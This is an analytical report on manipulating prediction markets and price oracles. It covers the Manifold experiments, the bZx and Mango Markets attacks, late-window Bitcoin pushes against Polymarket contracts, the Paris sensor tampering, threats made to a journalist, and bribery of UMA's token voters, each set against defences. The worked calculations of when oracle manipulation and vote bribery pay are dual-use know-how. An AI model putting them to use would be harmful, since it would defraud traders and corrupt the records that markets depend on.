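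Well-informed traders earned more when the large trader was present, which supports part of Hanson's argument. But the simulation has a fixed number of traders, so these profits could not attract new ones. Errors in the simulation last longer when the other traders are slow to change their estimates, and if those traders rely entirely on the market price, it can swing up and down instead of settling.

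Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested what happens when traders do not know that someone is manipulating the price. They made random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a prediction site that uses its own currency. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in about a third of the markets, lowered it by 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone. About 75% of the resulting 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets remained after a week, and 56% after 60 days.

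| Type of market | Share of the gap that disappeared within a week |
|---|---|
| All markets | 25% |
| Same question also on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% |
| No trading in the previous day | 19% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% |
| Number of traders below the median | 17% |

The busier markets and those with an outside forecast resisted better, although some of these differences could be due to chance. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap disappeared within a week.

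Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the bets' effect on prices lasted partly because the new prices looked plausible. Traders who learn from prices may treat a manipulator's bet as evidence and revise their own estimates. In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders would discount the bet because they know that a manipulator is present. Traders on Manifold had not been told of one, and there was no decision depending on the price, which might have made them suspicious.

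The markets were also very small. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2 in donations to charity. They later moved the prices in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. These bets moved each price by 4 points and cost $15.72 on average. The effect shrank over the next six days but did not disappear. A market deciding on a stadium would probably attract more money and attention. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a price change of the same size could last longer in a large market, because reversing it would cost more.

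Some markets correct themselves quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi recount a 1998 experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets at racetracks and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Races are held repeatedly, so the bettors may already have agreed on what the odds should be, and they learned the results quickly. By contrast, a bill comes up once, and traders may wait years to find out whether it raised welfare.

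If few traders respond, buying a decision costs much less than $10,000, because the construction company has to absorb $200,000 of opposing trades only if others offer them. Averaging the price over a period, a common defense against brief manipulation, would not have helped much on Manifold, because most of the price change lasted the whole week.

### Correlation and effect

Futarchy can also choose badly when nobody has a stake, because a conditional price reflects what usually accompanies a decision as well as what the decision causes. Suppose replacing a company's chief executive would always add $5 to its share price, but the board will replace her only if it learns the company is failing. Shares are worth $100 if the company is healthy and $50 if it is failing. Traders will price the shares at $55 if she goes and $100 if she stays, so replacing her appears to cost $45. The problem would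 shrink if the board promised to follow the prices, but it would remain if traders expected news about the company to affect the decision before the market closed. Deciding by a random draw would remove the problem, because the draw wouldn't depend on the company's health.

### Organizations run by token holders

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) run largely on blockchain code and have no central management. Their members usually decide by majority vote, with one vote per digital token they own, and in most cases anyone can buy more votes. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) considers prediction markets as a possible supplement to this voting. Strnad writes that when a DAO's aims are economic, the right decision is arguably the one that maximizes the token's price. The price would then give a futarchy a ready-made measure of welfare.

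Owning tokens gives members a reason to want good decisions, but other interests can outweigh it. Suppose a member owns 2% of a DAO's tokens, and a proposal would pay his firm $100,000 but reduce the total value of the tokens by $1 million. He would lose $20,000 on his tokens and still be $80,000 better off, so he could afford to lose almost that much in the decision market to get the proposal adopted. Large holders are common. Strnad cites a survey of 21 DAOs in which fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled most of the votes in 17 of them. Large holders may also have enough money to move the token's price, which determines what the contracts pay.

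## Settling on a price that participants can move

Some contracts pay according to a market price instead of an event such as an election. If the holder can also trade in that market, he can push the price in his favor just before settlement. He doesn't have to file a false report or bribe an official, because the new price comes from real trades with other people.

Hanson's argument that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders does not cover contracts that settle on a price the manipulator can move. With those contracts, the better-informed traders may lose instead.

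### When a push pays

Many futures contracts end with a payment instead of a delivery. Someone who agreed to buy a share at $10 receives $1 if its market price is $11 on the final day. *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1992) showed that a trader with no special information can profit from this arrangement. He buys futures, then buys the shares to push up the price used for settlement. He overpays for the shares, but he profits overall if he gains more than that on the futures.

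Suppose a share trades at $10 and every purchase of 100 shares raises the price by one cent. A trader who holds futures on 10,000 shares buys shares before settlement. After settlement the price returns to $10, and he sells the shares he bought.

| Shares he buys | Rise in price | Gain on futures | Loss on shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $1,000 | $50 | $950 |
| 10,000 | $1.00 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
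| 20,000 | $2.00 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

Doubling the push doubles his gain but quadruples his loss, because he buys twice as many shares and overpays twice as much for each. A small enough push is therefore profitable in this example, unless fees or penalties outweigh the gain. He profits most by buying as many shares as his futures cover.

Kumar and Seppi found that these profits fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows. However, *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) shows that manipulation of this kind can leave everyone worse off, including the manipulators. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) discusses an alleged case from September 2012 involving futures on the shares of individual Indian companies.

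### Lending against a price

Lending programs on blockchains also depend on market prices. A borrower deposits one asset as collateral and borrows another, up to a fraction of the collateral's value. Borrowers are usually anonymous, so no one can sue a borrower who disappears, and the program can only keep the collateral. It gets the collateral's value from a price oracle, which reports what an asset trades for.

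If the oracle's price is too high, the borrower can profit by not repaying. Suppose a token is worth $1, but he has pushed the oracle's price to $3, and the program lends 80% of the collateral's value at that price. He deposits one token, borrows $2.40 and never repays, for a profit of $1.40 minus what he spent to move the price.

Whether someone who moves a price has changed the event or only the record of it depends on how the price is used. A bet on Bitcoin's price at noon is about that price, so someone who moves it has manipulated the outcome. A lender uses the price to estimate what she could sell the collateral for later. A brief push hardly changes that amount, so in lending, moving the price is closer to tampering with a measurement.

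Flash loans made this attack possible for people with little money of their own. A blockchain can combine many steps into one transaction and cancel them all if any step fails. A program can therefore lend a huge sum without collateral, because if the borrower doesn't repay it before the transaction ends, the blockchain cancels the loan and everything the borrower did with it.

In February 2020, attackers used flash loans twice within a week against bZx, a lending and trading program on the Ethereum blockchain. In the first attack, the attacker placed a large bet that made bZx push up the price of a token, then sold his own tokens at the higher price. In the second, the attacker borrowed 7,500 ether, Ethereum's currency, and spent 900 of it driving up the price of sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The price more than doubled on the exchanges that bZx used to value sUSD. The attacker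 spent about 3,500 ether on more sUSD at roughly its normal price, deposited the sUSD as collateral and borrowed about 6,800 ether from bZx. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had about 2,400 ether left, then worth more than $600,000.

### The Mango Markets trades

Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain with its own token, MNGO. Its customers could borrow one another's deposits and bet on MNGO's price with perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Mango counted unrealized profits on these futures as collateral for loans.

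On October 11, 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg allegedly used this rule to take about $110 million. The details come from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Avraham Eisenberg* (2022), and from civil complaints by two American regulators, the CFTC (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Avraham Eisenberg*, 2023) and the SEC (2023).

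According to these complaints, Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. At about 6:24 p.m., one account sold the other futures on 488 million MNGO at $0.0382 each, a position of about $19 million. Only about 500 million of the tokens were in circulation. For every cent that MNGO rose, the buying account would gain $4.9 million and the selling account would lose the same amount.

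Eisenberg controlled both accounts, so losses on one bet would offset his gains on the other, but only up to the losing account's $5 million deposit. Mango and its other customers would bear any further losses.

Two minutes later he began buying MNGO on the three exchanges whose prices Mango's oracle averaged. On one of them, where people normally traded about 120,000 MNGO an hour, he paid about $75,000 for a little over a million tokens while the price rose from about $0.04 to $0.45. The SEC's list of his orders includes a purchase of 25 tokens at $0.455 each, about $11 in all, 67 seconds after his first purchase. According to the CFTC, the price peaked at $0.13 and $0.91 on the other two exchanges. Mango's own price reached $0.54.

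In its complaint, the SEC counts more than 4.5 million tokens bought, while the figures for the three exchanges in the prosecutors' complaint add up to more than 20 million. Even the larger number is only about 4% of the 488 million tokens his futures covered.

At $0.54, the winning account showed a profit of about $245 million. Eisenberg withdrew the first $50 million at about 6:29 p.m., three minutes after he started buying, and continued until he had borrowed nearly everything available. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about $0.02, which left the futures securing his loans with a loss of almost $9 million. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that MNGO holders approved.

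The attack was cheap because few people were offering to sell MNGO. Suppose sellers offer 100,000 tokens at each cent from $0.05 to $0.50. A buyer could raise the price to $0.50 by purchasing them all for about $1.3 million. If sellers offered 200 times as many tokens at each price, the same push would cost about $250 million, more than twice what Eisenberg borrowed. Mango let customers take positions as large as they could fund, regardless of how easily they could move the token's price.

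### Averages, medians and limits

Lenders can reduce the effect of a brief push on the price by using a time-weighted average, which weights each price by how long it lasts. Suppose a token trades at $0.04, someone pushes it to $0.54 for three minutes, and the lender uses the average of the last 30 minutes. The average rises only to $0.09. Averaging also stops a simple flash-loan attack, because the attacker must borrow and repay within one transaction, before the average can change.

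An attacker can still move the average by holding the price up for longer. If he keeps it at $0.54 for 20 minutes, the average reaches about $0.37. But he must keep buying from everyone who wants to sell at that price, so a longer averaging period makes the attack more expensive.

The drawback is that an average lags behind a genuine price change. Suppose a token falls from $1 to $0.50 and stays there. Ten minutes later, the 30-minute average is still $0.83. A program that lends 80% of this value will lend $0.67 against a token that anyone can buy for $0.50. Borrowers can then profit by buying the token, borrowing against it and never repaying, even though nobody has manipulated the price. The lender will also be slow to sell collateral that no longer covers existing loans.

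Another defense is to take the median, or middle value, of the prices on several exchanges. If only the exchange where MNGO reached $0.91 had moved, the average of the three would have been $0.33, but the median would have stayed at $0.04. This would not have stopped Eisenberg, who allegedly pushed up all three prices, because the median of $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91 is $0.45. A median of three prices can also lag slightly, because it does not reflect a genuine change on one exchange until a second exchange moves too.

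A limit on borrowing reduces what an attacker can gain. If Mango had lent at most $1 million against MNGO and its futures, Eisenberg could not have recovered even the $5 million deposit in his losing account. This defense doesn't delay the price, but it also restricts honest borrowers. A limit that is safe while many people trade a token may become too high once trading declines.

### Polymarket's five-minute bet

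On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window begins every five minutes, day and night. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines whether traders pushed Bitcoin's price to win these bets.

At first, the contract compared one price reading at the start with one at the end. Both came from Chainlink, which has several defenses against a false price. Data companies each calculate an average price across exchanges, giving more weight to larger trades. Each operator in Chainlink's network takes the median of these averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' results.

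Moving Bitcoin's price on one exchange can still affect this price. Traders profit from price differences by buying Bitcoin where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive, which keeps the exchanges' prices close together. If someone moves the price on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, the other prices tend to follow. Binance's price was usually within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's.

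That is enough to decide many bets. In half of the windows, Bitcoin's price on Binance changed by less than 0.066%. A manipulator therefore needs to move the price only slightly, and only in the last few seconds. The stakes were also substantial. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket, each paying up to $1, and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

### The last ten seconds

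The launch created a natural experiment, because nobody could have traded to influence the five-minute contract before it existed. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading in the eight weeks after the launch with trading from July to October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short Bitcoin contracts. They measured net order flow, which is the value of Bitcoin that traders actively bought minus the value they actively sold.

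After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%, compared with the earlier part of the window and the period before the launch. Price changes in those seconds became about 15% larger. The increase in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the bet was still close to even ten seconds before the end. In these windows, a small push to the price is most likely to change the winner.

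In the ten seconds after settlement, the price reversed about a tenth of its movement from the ten seconds before settlement in most windows, and a quarter in the close ones. There had been no such reversal before the launch. If traders had been responding to news about Bitcoin's value, there would have been no reason for the price to move back. However, most of the movement did not reverse within those ten seconds, so the reversals don't show that every large order was an attempt at manipulation.

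To find the most likely cases, Dai and colleagues selected the 10% of windows with the largest pushes, about 1,600. In each, net order flow in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times its typical size earlier in the window. They did not use the contract's price or result to select windows. The selected windows were more common overnight and on weekends, when fewer people trade and an order of the same size moves the price further.

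The next table shows how often the less likely side won in windows where a large push favored it, and how often it won in the other windows.

| Polymarket's chance for the favorite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins in other windows | Underdog wins after a large push in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

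When a large push went against a side that Polymarket's traders considered almost certain to win, that side lost about a third of the time. About half of the large pushes in these lopsided windows favored the underdog. If a manipulator can buy the underdog for less than $0.10 and it wins 34% of the time, he receives several times his stake on average, before subtracting the cost of moving Bitcoin's price.

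This comparison probably overstates the effect of manipulation. Heavy buying tends to accompany a rising price whatever the buyers' motives, so an underdog should win more often when traders are buying it heavily than in an average window. A comparison with equally large orders placed for other reasons would isolate the effect better.

### Who won and who lost

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of every wallet (an account on the blockchain). They classified a wallet as a manipulator's if it traded in at least five of the large-push windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test. Together they made $8.2 million in the large-push windows and only about $90,000 in all the other windows.

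Professional market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the large-push windows. The remaining traders, mostly ordinary customers, lost $7.6 million, or about $4,700 per window, compared with about $220 per window at other times.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they identify manipulators by profit rather than intent. Some wallets may have met the test by luck, and lucky wallets would also tend to break even in the other windows. The study could not link the wallets to orders on Binance, so it does not show that the people who won the bets also pushed the price. The $8.2 million does not subtract fees or any losses the manipulators made on their Bitcoin trades.

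### A loss without a visible fee

In Dai and colleagues' model, an ordinary buyer can lose even if no manipulator trades during her window. Suppose she pays $0.50 for a contract that pays out if Bitcoin rises. Afterwards, one trader places an early Bitcoin order and another places a late one. Dealers raise Bitcoin's price after a buy and lower it after a sell, because some traders know where the price is heading.

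An early sell followed by a late buy would normally return the price to its starting point and make the contract an even bet. But the dealers know that the late buyer could be a manipulator with no information about Bitcoin, so they raise the price by less than the early sell lowered it, and it ends slightly below where it started. The ordinary buyer's chance of winning in this case falls to about 37%.

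Across all possible sequences of orders, the buyer's chance falls from 50% to 47%, so she loses about three cents per contract on average. Manipulators place only about 4% of the contract orders in this example. She would not notice the cost by comparing the prices at which she can buy and sell the contract, because both are still $0.50.

In the model, the suspicion of manipulation also makes Bitcoin easier to trade, because dealers worry less that a late buyer knows something they don't and so offer her a better price. Consistent with this, dealers on Binance offered about 19% more Bitcoin near the current price at the end of close windows. But the closing price contains less information about Bitcoin's value, because some of the orders behind it come from people trying to win a bet.

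### Could the orders be hedges?

An innocent explanation is that market makers were hedging. A market maker who has sold many contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises will lose money if it does. She can offset this risk by buying Bitcoin, and her purchases might push the price up without her intending to change the result.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, a market maker has almost nothing to protect against in the nearly decided windows, because a small change in Bitcoin's price barely changes the value of the contract when one side is almost certain to win. Yet large pushes overturned a third of these bets. A market maker might need to buy Bitcoin after a push had made the result uncertain again, but that would not explain the original push.

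The second reason is timing. Market makers sold contracts steadily throughout the five-minute window, so one would expect them to buy Bitcoin steadily too. Instead, net buying on Binance was close to zero 215 seconds into the window, and about $1.7 million of it came in the last ten seconds.

This argument is strongest for the nearly decided bets. In the close windows, a small price change can greatly affect the contract's value, so some late orders there could be hedges.

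### Longer windows and an averaged price

Polymarket also offers a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, which began in October 2025 and originally settled the same way. In the four months before the five-minute contract appeared, net order flow in the last ten seconds of the fifteen-minute windows rose by only about 7%. Dai and colleagues detected no increase in price changes and no reversal afterwards.

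In their model, this results from the extra time for ordinary trading. Bitcoin's price is likely to be further from its starting point after fifteen minutes than after five, so a push of a given size changes the winner less often. But if price changes are random, a typical fifteen-minute change is only about 1.7 times as large as a five-minute one, so the longer window alone may not explain such a large difference. Traders may also not have learned the strategy yet.

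The second repair gives stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues published the first version of their paper on June 30, 2026, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on time-weighted averages. From August 14, the five-minute contract used an average over 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much, so a push that raises Bitcoin by 0.06% raises the average by 0.01%.

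The researchers compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the new rule.

| | Before averaging (May 20–August 6) | 60-second average (August 14–October 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra order flow in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Increase in close windows, compared with others | 3.3 times as large | No detectable difference |
| Underdog's wins against a favorite at 90% or more, after a large push in its favor | 27% | 2.5% |
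| The same underdog's wins in other windows | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected manipulators' wallets in large-push windows | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Dai and colleagues chose the 921 wallets, a new group, by applying their earlier test to the period before the change. Only 323 of these wallets still traded under the new rule. Part of the fall in profit could have happened anyway, because wallets that had won by luck would not be expected to keep winning. Publicity about the study may also have discouraged some manipulators.

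The changes on Binance do not depend on which wallets the researchers chose. Polymarket's settlement formula should not affect how often news about Bitcoin arrives in close windows, so the disappearance of the extra orders in those windows is good evidence that many traders had placed them to win the bets.

Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their orders over the full 60 seconds. Dai and colleagues found slightly more trading in the earlier part of that minute, but the extra trading was not concentrated in the close windows. They also found that no more money moved between traders in the windows with the largest net order flow over the minute than in other windows.

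Averaging has a smaller drawback here than in lending. A lender needs to know what collateral is worth now, so an old price can cost her money. Traders in the Bitcoin contract know they are betting on a 60-second average, so they can take the earlier prices into account when they decide what to pay.

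## Tampering with the record or with those who judge it

Averaging protected the Bitcoin contract because a trader had to keep spending money to hold the price up. Other contracts settle on a sensor reading, a news report or a vote about what happened, and these can be much cheaper to change. A trader who changes one of them can win a bet without affecting the event itself.

### A sensor at a Paris airport

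Polymarket offers contracts on the highest temperature recorded in a city on a given day. Until April 2026, it settled the Paris contracts with readings from a station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

On April 15, the temperature there reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to station data in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. One trader had bet that 18°C would not be the day's high. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that this trader staked $119 and made a $21,398 profit. At those odds, a contract paying $1 cost about half a cent, so other traders must have thought 18°C was almost certain to be the day's high.

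The sensor had also recorded a sudden rise of about 4 degrees on the evening of April 6. That day another account won nearly $14,000 on a $735 bet, according to DL News. Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount.

There is good evidence that the April 15 reading was false. Bubblemaps, a blockchain analytics firm, found that no other station in the area recorded the rise. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments".

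It is less clear how anyone might have done it. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali thought someone had probably placed a heating device near the sensor, according to Τα Νέα's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. Weather enthusiasts and traders on internet forums came up with the popular theory that it was a hairdryer, though some of them suggested a lighter instead. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, note that nobody had confirmed the cause.

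The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4. The latest official account is *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July 17 notice in which the ANJ, France's gambling regulator, announced an order blocking Polymarket's website. The notice says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and mentions no arrest. The winning bets were suspicious, but they do not prove that the bettors tampered with the sensor.

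A contract on the day's high is unusually easy to win this way, because a single brief peak decides it. Five extra degrees for 12 minutes would raise a one-hour average by only 1 degree, from 16.9°C to 17.9°C, probably not enough to beat the afternoon's average.

On April 19, Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. It made no announcement and did not reverse the payouts, Τα Νέα reports. Critics objected that the contract still depended on a single source.

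False readings can also harm people who have nothing to do with the bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for takeoffs and landings. Hallali noticed the jump quickly because his firm was monitoring the same station for clients at the airport. The firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets set conditions.

### Pressure on a reporter

On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile landed in a forested area outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, about 500 meters from homes. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that it had hit open ground and injured nobody. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* that strangers then began asking him to write that Israel had intercepted the missile and that only fragments had fallen.

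Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the contract's rules, an intercepted missile did not count as a strike, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. People who had bet against a strike therefore stood to gain if the official account changed from a missile to fragments of an intercepted one.

They tried several methods. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to promise a correction. An acquaintance of another journalist admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered that journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. A man calling himself Haim then sent death threats and details about Fabian's family, and said the story would cost him and others $900,000. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the threatening messages.

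Fabian did not change his report, and he went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

With $900,000 at stake, threats that raised the chance of winning by only 2 percentage points would be worth $18,000 on average, and sending messages costs almost nothing. Fabian had never agreed to judge a bet, so he had no bond to lose and received no fee for the risk. He worries that another journalist might accept a share of the winnings.

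Asking for a second news report might not have helped. One of the people pressing Fabian complained that India's *Economic Times* was already quoting his story. Two publications can agree because one copied the other, so a bettor who gets the original changed may change both.

### A false advance on a war map

In November 2025, traders bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. The contract depended on a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. Polymarket's rules counted a particular intersection as captured if any part of it was shaded red on the map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, even if Russia later lost control of it.

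Someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. 404 Media reports that the advance vanished from the map after the bet resolved. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, some traders stood to profit by up to 33,000%, or $330 for every dollar bet.

ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an unauthorized edit, and apologized. Responsible Statecraft reports that the institute removed the employee. The timing suggests a connection with the bets but does not show that the employee placed one or took a bribe.

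The accounts also disagree about when the edit happened. 404 Media puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, about 18 hours before the contract's deadline. ISW says the edit happened on the night of November 15–16, Eastern time, which would be close to the deadline.

ISW says it removed the edit before its next day's work began, so the error did little harm to the map. But a contract that requires only a moment of red shading can pay out on an error before the mapmakers correct it. A rule requiring the shading to remain for several days would have given them time to find the error.

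### How UMA settles a dispute

People can also corrupt the judges who read the evidence. Polymarket's usual judges are the holders of UMA's tokens. UMA calls its system an optimistic oracle, because it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody challenges it. The process works as follows:

1. After the event, a proposer submits an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong has a short period, usually two hours, to challenge it by putting down an equal bond.
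3. If nobody does, the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
4. If someone does, Polymarket asks the question again. A second challenge sends it to UMA's token holders.
5. Holders who have deposited their tokens vote in proportion to their deposits. They submit their votes in secret, then reveal them.
6. The winner of the dispute recovers the bond and receives part of the loser's. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their deposit, about 0.1%, which goes to voters in the majority.

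The program has no independent way to check the answer, so it fines voters who disagree with the majority. An honest voter therefore loses money if most people lie. The system relies on voters expecting one another to choose the truth because it is the most obvious answer to agree on.

The penalty is also small compared with what a voter might have bet. Someone with $1 million of tokens loses about $1,000 for voting with the minority. If a false result would win her $50,000 on Polymarket, she has good reason to risk the penalty.

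### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Traders had bet about $7 million on it. The contract settled as "yes" late that month, although the two governments did not sign a deal until April 30.

Critics called this an attack on the oracle, saying that one large holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, for the false answer. If so, the holder had a lot of influence but still needed other voters, with at least another quarter of the votes, to choose the same answer.

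UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack, saying that the large holders who decided the vote regularly vote in disputes and did not trade on Polymarket. The reported profits also give little support to the idea of a costly attack, since the largest were in the tens of thousands of dollars, while 5 million tokens were worth several million. A trader could have spread larger winnings over many accounts, but that possibility alone does not show that anyone did.

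A simpler explanation is that voters wanted to avoid the penalty. A voter who expects the others to vote "yes" avoids it by doing the same, even if she thinks "yes" is wrong. The system can therefore produce a false result even if nobody bribes the voters and they have placed no bets. Under either explanation, traders who had correctly bet against a deal lost their money.

Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules. It refused to give refunds, saying that this was not a market failure.

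In August 2025, UMA began to let only people on an approved list propose answers to Polymarket's questions. The list included people with a good record of past proposals. This should reduce careless or premature answers. But anyone can still challenge an answer, and the token holders still decide the result, so the change does not stop someone from corrupting their vote.

### What it costs to corrupt a vote

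A vote of this kind is secure against a purely self-interested attacker only if

cost of corrupting the vote > profit from the false result

Suppose token holders normally vote with 20 million tokens, each worth $1. An attacker buys slightly more than half of these tokens from existing voters for about $10 million. He then votes for a false answer. People lose confidence in the oracle, the tokens fall to $0.20, and he sells his for about $2 million. Corrupting the vote cost him about $8 million.

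Before the vote, he also bought contracts that pay $1 if the false answer wins. They cost only $0.05 each because nearly everyone expected the true answer to win.

| Contracts he holds | Profit on contracts | Loss on tokens | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $4.75 million | $8 million | Loses $3.25 million |
| 10 million | $9.5 million | $8 million | Gains $1.5 million |
| 50 million | $47.5 million | $8 million | Gains $39.5 million |

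The attack becomes profitable at about 8.4 million contracts. Betting can grow past this point without raising the value of UMA's tokens, since people who bet on Polymarket do not have to buy them. The attacker can also use the same tokens to decide several disputes at once. To deter the attack, the cost of corruption must therefore exceed what he could win from all of the disputes together, even if each market is small.

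This example may overstate the attacker's cost. If people think the voters made an honest mistake, the tokens might fall only to $0.90, and he would lose about $1 million. He could also bet against the token and profit from its fall.

An operator could restore the condition by limiting the bets. With a limit of 5 million contracts across all markets that one vote could decide, the attack in the table would lose money. But the operator would have to lower the limit whenever the tokens lost value. The operator could instead charge fees and use the money to buy tokens, which would raise their price, but honest traders would pay for the protection.

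### A bribe that may cost nothing

An attacker may not need to buy any tokens. In 2015, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a bribe that pays voters only if they vote falsely and lose. He called it the P + epsilon attack, because the bribe equals P, the reward for voting with the majority, plus epsilon, a small extra amount.

Suppose 101 people each have one vote. Anyone who votes with the majority receives $10, and everyone else receives nothing. The briber promises $11 to each person who votes for the false answer if the true answer wins. A voter's payments are now:

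| Her vote | Most others vote truthfully | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| True, with or without the bribe | $10 | $0 |
| False, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| False, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe, a voter earns $1 more by voting falsely than by voting truthfully if most others are truthful, and $10 more if most others lie. If the others split 50–50, her vote decides the result and she receives $10 either way. Voting falsely is therefore never worse and usually better. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins, the voting system pays everyone $10, and the briber pays nothing.

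The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable. At most 50 people could vote falsely and lose, so he could owe up to $550. He can put this amount into a blockchain program that pays automatically, so voters do not have to trust him.

The same reasoning applies to the holders of the 20 million tokens, although they also care about the tokens' price. Suppose 100 people own equal shares, worth $200,000 each. A holder who votes with the minority loses $200 in penalties and misses a reward of up to about $200. If the false answer wins, her tokens lose $160,000 in value, but her vote is unlikely to decide the result. If she thinks the chance that it will is one in 1,000, voting falsely costs her an average of $160 in token value.

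A promise of $600 would cover all of these amounts. If 49 holders accepted it and lost, the briber would owe $29,400, far less than the $8 million it cost to buy the vote. This calculation assumes that holders care only about money, believe the promise, and do not organize against the briber.

A single holder with 25% of the tokens would be much harder to bribe this way, because her tokens would lose $4 million in value and her vote would be far more likely to decide the result. Concentrated ownership therefore gives some protection against this bribe, but it also makes it easier for one person to swing a vote in favor of her own bets, as the critics alleged in the minerals case.

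### Making the judges harder to corrupt

The voters can make the briber pay $550 and still have the truth win if 50 of the 101 vote falsely and 51 vote truthfully. No voter gains by switching sides, because a truthful voter who switched would make the false answer win and still receive $10, while a false voter who switched would receive $10 instead of $11. But the voters must agree on who takes which side, and a single mistake can give the briber the result he wants for free.

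Keeping votes secret permanently would make the bribe harder to offer, because the briber could not check who had earned it. UMA's votes are secret only until the voters reveal them. The temporary secrecy prevents people from copying votes already cast, but the reveal lets a briber's program check whom to pay.

Some blockchain courts let the losing side appeal to a larger panel. If an appeal raises the number of voters from 101 to 203, the most the briber might have to pay rises from $550 to $1,111. Appeals also give honest voters time to discover the bribe and respond. However, the last panel faces the same payments as the first, so a briber with enough money can wait and bribe that panel.

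A stronger threat is to split the system. After a serious dispute, Augur, an older blockchain prediction market, can fork into separate copies, one for each possible answer, and each token holder must choose one. If users continue only with the truthful copy, tokens in the false copy become worthless. A holder in the earlier example who supported the false answer would then risk her whole $200,000 instead of a few hundred dollars, so a $600 bribe would no longer tempt her.

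A fork works only if users recognize the truthful copy and move to it. It also cannot duplicate outside money. If traders have deposited real dollars, or digital tokens that a company redeems for dollars, some person or company must decide which copy receives them and so becomes the judge.

Taking the median of several sources, as some lenders do with exchange prices, also makes a record harder to tamper with. If the Paris contract had used the median of three stations' highs, heating one sensor would probably not have been enough, since no other station showed the jump on April 15. The stations would need to be far enough apart that one person could not easily reach two of them, but close enough to measure similar weather. A contract about a war could require two reporters who had each checked the facts themselves.

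When the truth can be found but is too expensive to find every time, an operator can investigate a random selection of disputes and penalize voters according to the findings. Suppose the operator investigates one dispute in ten, and a holder forfeits $20,000 if investigators find that she voted falsely. Lying then costs her $2,000 on average, however the other voters behave. A briber would have to compensate her for this even if his answer won, so he could no longer corrupt the vote for free.

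The investigators must themselves be hard to bribe, and they must be able to find an answer. Météo-France could send technicians to inspect its instruments, but no inspection can settle whether an ambiguous announcement counts as a minerals deal. The operator must also hold the money until the investigation ends. In Paris, Météo-France found evidence of tampering, but Polymarket left the payouts in place.

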